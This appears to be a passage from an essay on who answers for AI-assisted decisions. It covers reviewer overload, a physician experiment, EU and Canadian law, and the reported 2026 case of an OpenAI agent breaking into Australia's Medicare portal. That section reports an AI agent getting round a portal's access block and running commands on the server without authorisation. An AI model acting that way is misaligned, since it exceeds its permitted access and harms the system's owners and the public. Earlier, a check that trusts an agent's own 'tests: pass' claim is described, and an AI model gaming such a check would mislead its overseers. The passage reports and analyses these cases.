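Whether this happens depends on $G$, the number of decisions that arrive in a given time, and $H$, the number a reviewer can properly check in the same time. Suppose 1,000 decisions arrive each day and a proper check takes five minutes. One reviewer can check 96 in eight hours, so $G$ is more than ten times $H$. If she signs all 1,000, she has about 29 seconds for each, with no breaks. If she checks 96 properly and signs the other 904 unread, her approvals all look the same in the records.

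Romanchuk and Bondar argue that above some ratio of $G$ to $H$, approval becomes a ritual. The reviewer stops reading the work and looks for signs that it is fine, such as a green tick from the automated tests. Adding tests can make this worse, because the reviewer then has more ticks to look at in the same amount of time. A tick may not even show that the tests ran. In one of their examples, a program searches an agent's report for the words "tests: pass" and accepts them as proof. When something goes wrong, the reviewer points to the tests, whose results rest on the agent's own claim that it had finished.

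The argument assumes that the number of decisions can outgrow any fixed number of reviewers, that each decision needs its own formal approval, that the organisation values speed over thorough review, and that people are responsible for individual decisions but not for whole batches. The model covers only decisions that are irreversible or would have serious consequences if wrong.

Romanchuk and Bondar observed no reviewers, and they write that their conclusion follows from their assumptions and needs no empirical validation. The logic needs none, but only evidence can show how often the assumptions hold. They also assume that review collapses at a threshold instead of getting gradually worse. A reviewer with two minutes might catch half the errors she would catch in five minutes, and some errors, such as a payment to the wrong name, take only seconds to spot.

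The benefits office example shows why the assumptions matter. Checking its 670 flags at five minutes each would take one officer about 56 hours, or seven working days. Even at two hours per flag, eight officers could finish in about a month. Claimant numbers don't multiply overnight, as the output of AI agents can, so if officers have no time to check the flags, it is because the agency hired too few officers or set the deadlines too tight.

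Even in a real responsibility vacuum, someone decided how many files each reviewer gets. A manager who assigns 1,000 a day can work out that an eight-hour day leaves about 29 seconds for each, so the manager has both the authority to set the number and the capacity to understand its effect. Romanchuk and Bondar's claim is only about individual approvals, and their remedies all involve decisions at the manager's level. An organisation can slow the flow to what people can check, make someone responsible for batches, or let the system decide and accept liability itself.

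Responsibility for a batch is more practical than it may sound. Suppose the reviewer spends her day checking 96 randomly chosen flags out of 1,000. If 27% of all the flags are right, her estimate of that share will usually be within 9 percentage points. She can't vouch for any particular letter, but she knows enough to refuse to send the batch.

### Telling doctors who is responsible

If a reviewer has time, telling her clearly that she is responsible might help. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, tested this by randomly assigning 105 licensed physicians on a Chinese online platform to four groups. After they excluded nine physicians who failed attention checks, each group had 24.

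Each physician diagnosed ten written cases adapted from China's medical licensing exam. They gave a first diagnosis and rated their confidence in it, then saw a diagnosis and reasons from ChatGPT, running OpenAI's GPT-5.2. If the two diagnoses differed, they could change theirs. One group read beforehand that the physician was fully responsible, and another read that physician and AI shared responsibility equally. The "dynamic" group saw reminders about responsibility when physician and AI disagreed. A control group got no such instructions.

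| Group | Correct final diagnoses, out of 240 | Average gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 142 (59%) | 0.150 |
| Physician fully responsible | 143 (60%) | 0.193 |
| Equal responsibility | 119 (50%) | 0.383 |
| Dynamic responsibility | 172 (72%) | 0.040 |

Telling physicians that they were fully responsible made no detectable difference to their accuracy, but the experiment was small, and the true effect could plausibly be anything from 9 points worse to 10 points better. Equal responsibility may have made accuracy worse, though that difference could be due to chance. Accuracy improved in the dynamic group, and that improvement is unlikely to be due to chance.

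Physicians in both the equal and dynamic groups changed their diagnoses more often than those in the control group. The groups had started out about equally accurate, so any difference in their final accuracy depended on which diagnoses they changed. This fits the idea that a reminder at the moment of disagreement makes people check more carefully. But the reminder might work just as well without mentioning responsibility. A fifth group that saw only "please check this case again" would help settle this.

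The gaps in the last column are harder to interpret. Liu and Wu define them as absolute differences between confidence and correctness, but over ten cases, even a perfectly calibrated physician's confidence would typically differ from her score by about 0.1 by chance. A gap of 0.04 would make sense if overconfidence and underconfidence had cancelled out in the average, but it would then be weaker evidence about individual physicians.

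Nobody in the experiment could harm a patient or face a lawsuit, so the on-screen statement that physicians were "fully responsible" had no real consequences. A real threat of liability might make physicians more careful, or it might make them follow whichever diagnosis was easier to defend in court. Liu and Wu did not measure how responsible the physicians felt. They suggest, as a possible explanation rather than a finding, that sharing responsibility with the AI made physicians less vigilant. They also warn that people may start to ignore the reminders after seeing them many times.

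### Whom the law makes answerable

Lawmakers and courts can put pressure on people with more power than the officer. Their rules differ in whom they hold answerable:

| Rule or ruling | Who must answer | For what |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Developers of high-risk AI, with related duties for the organisations that use it | Making human review possible |
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 22 | Organisations that make automated decisions, which can include firms that only supply a score | Serious decisions made solely by machine |
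| Revised EU Product Liability Directive | Manufacturers, including software developers | Injury and some other harm from defective products |
| *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) | The company that runs a chatbot | Wrong information that a customer reasonably relied on |
| California's 2026 law on firing | Employers | Firing decisions made by AI alone |

Article 14 comes closest to the usual remedy. Developers must design high-risk systems so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, disregard or reverse the output, and stay aware of automation bias, which the article names. Under Article 26, organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The rules cover software that public bodies use to grant, reduce or reclaim essential benefits. But neither article sets a minimum time per file, and being aware of automation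 bias is little protection if, as Green reports, the bias persists after training. Developers must also state how accurate the system is, but a vendor might try to meet that duty with the same "95% accurate" figure that would mislead the officer.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force that July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers.

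Article 22 of the GDPR already applies. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects, with exceptions for some contracts, for consent and for decisions that national law authorises. Green complained that an organisation could avoid the rule by adding a token reviewer. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. The agency argued that it had only supplied the score and that the lender had made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant might have been unable to get an explanation of the score, because the lender didn't know how it was produced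 and SCHUFA would have had no duty to say.

On this reasoning, whether Article 22 applies can depend on how much people rely on a system as well as on who signs the letter. If the benefits officers sign off on almost every flag, the agency would find it harder to argue that people make the decisions. But the ruling was about credit scores, and a national law with suitable safeguards could still allow the agency to automate its decisions.

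The Product Liability Directive is mainly about compensation. It treats software as a product, and an injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless. If the manufacturer disobeys a court order to disclose relevant evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective. A court can also presume this if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and a defect seems likely. The postmasters faced the opposite presumption, that the computer was working properly. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, through each EU country's own laws. It covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, so a patient harmed by faulty diagnostic software could use it. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, such as that of the man who lost his rent money.

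In the Canadian case, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot replied that customers could claim the bereavement discount within 90 days of buying a ticket. According to another page of the site, the airline did not give the discount after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay. The airline in effect suggested to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

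Air Canada also said that Moffatt could have found the right information on the other page. The tribunal replied that a customer has no reason to think one part of a company's website more accurate than another. It in effect accepted that trusting the chatbot because it appeared on the airline's own site was reasonable, and it made the airline pay for the mistake. Other courts don't have to follow a small-claims decision, but the reasoning is simple enough to apply in other cases. A company is responsible for what is on its website, so the tribunal did not need to decide what a chatbot is.

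California's 2026 law concerns employers who leave the decision to fire someone entirely to AI. Like Article 22, it raises the question of how much a person must do before the decision counts as theirs. A manager who spends 29 seconds on each dismissal has technically taken part. If that is enough, the worker has a named person to complain to, but the dismissal has received little review.

### The Medicare portal in Australia

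In June 2026 an AI agent run by OpenAI broke into an Australian government website, and the company did not document what had happened until about two months later. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament. OpenAI had given the agent, a program that can browse the web and take actions by itself, a research question about public spending on medicine. According to the article, the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. The agent tried unsuccessfully to get non-public data from a health research institute, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. This was on 18 June in the United States and before dawn on 19 June in Australia.

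The agent first used the portal normally. When the portal blocked its access to some information, it chose to "scale the fence", in the words of the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. It found a way to make the server run its commands without an account or password. It then read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files and created a small test file. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records, and Marles called the impact relatively minor.

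#### Who disclosed it

OpenAI found the breach during a review of billions of agent runs, which it began after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. No team could have approved every step in so many runs, so this case is much closer to Romanchuk and Bondar's vacuum than the benefits office is. But people still decided to let an agent without the usual safeguards use the open internet.

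OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August. OpenAI told Services Australia, which runs Medicare, on 10 September, in an email to an address for public tips. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts". Services Australia staff first looked at the email almost 36 hours after it arrived, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the breach public on 24 September. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) adds that he wanted investigators to find out why the government's own systems had missed it.

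#### Who accepted fault

Unlike Air Canada, which had tried to blame its chatbot, OpenAI did not blame the agent. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. "We should have handled our responsibilities better," he said, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had declined to attend.

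A member of the inquiry asked why OpenAI had not gone straight to ministers. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that Kwon said people had thought of the breach as a technical matter and wanted to tell their technical counterparts, which he admitted was "not good enough". This was an answer in Tigard's sense, since it gave a reason that Australians could judge. But Kwon spoke for the company and referred only to "people", so he did not identify who had chosen the email address or who had allowed the agent to run as it did.

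#### What has followed

OpenAI says it now monitors models live during training, with an alarm if they misuse the internet. It also promised to report breaches before it fully understands them. Kwon told the inquiry that the week before, the company had alerted the New South Wales government to another hack within 48 hours. That is far quicker than in the Medicare case, though this is the company's own account.

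Nobody has faced charges. A government taskforce was to examine whether anyone had broken the law, but the Australian Federal Police said in November that it had received no formal report of a crime, had not opened an investigation and saw no need for further action at that stage. Computer-crime laws often require intent to gain unauthorised access, which is hard to show when a company says its software did something nobody intended. Albanese did not directly answer when a reporter asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

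On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had ordered after the breach. They include mandatory reporting by AI companies and a possible offence of "failure to prevent", which would apply when a company's model does harm that the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop. A prosecutor would not need to prove that anyone at the company wanted the agent to break in. A court would ask what precautions the company had taken beforehand, as Smith did about the doctor who hadn't read his journal. It would still be hard to decide what counts as reasonable when few people outside the company understand how it tests its models.

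The government also plans a regulator that can penalise AI companies and have experts test their models independently. It intends to introduce the legislation in 2027. CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament they would welcome a duty to report breaches by their agents, and acknowledged that for now they decide for themselves whether to disclose them.
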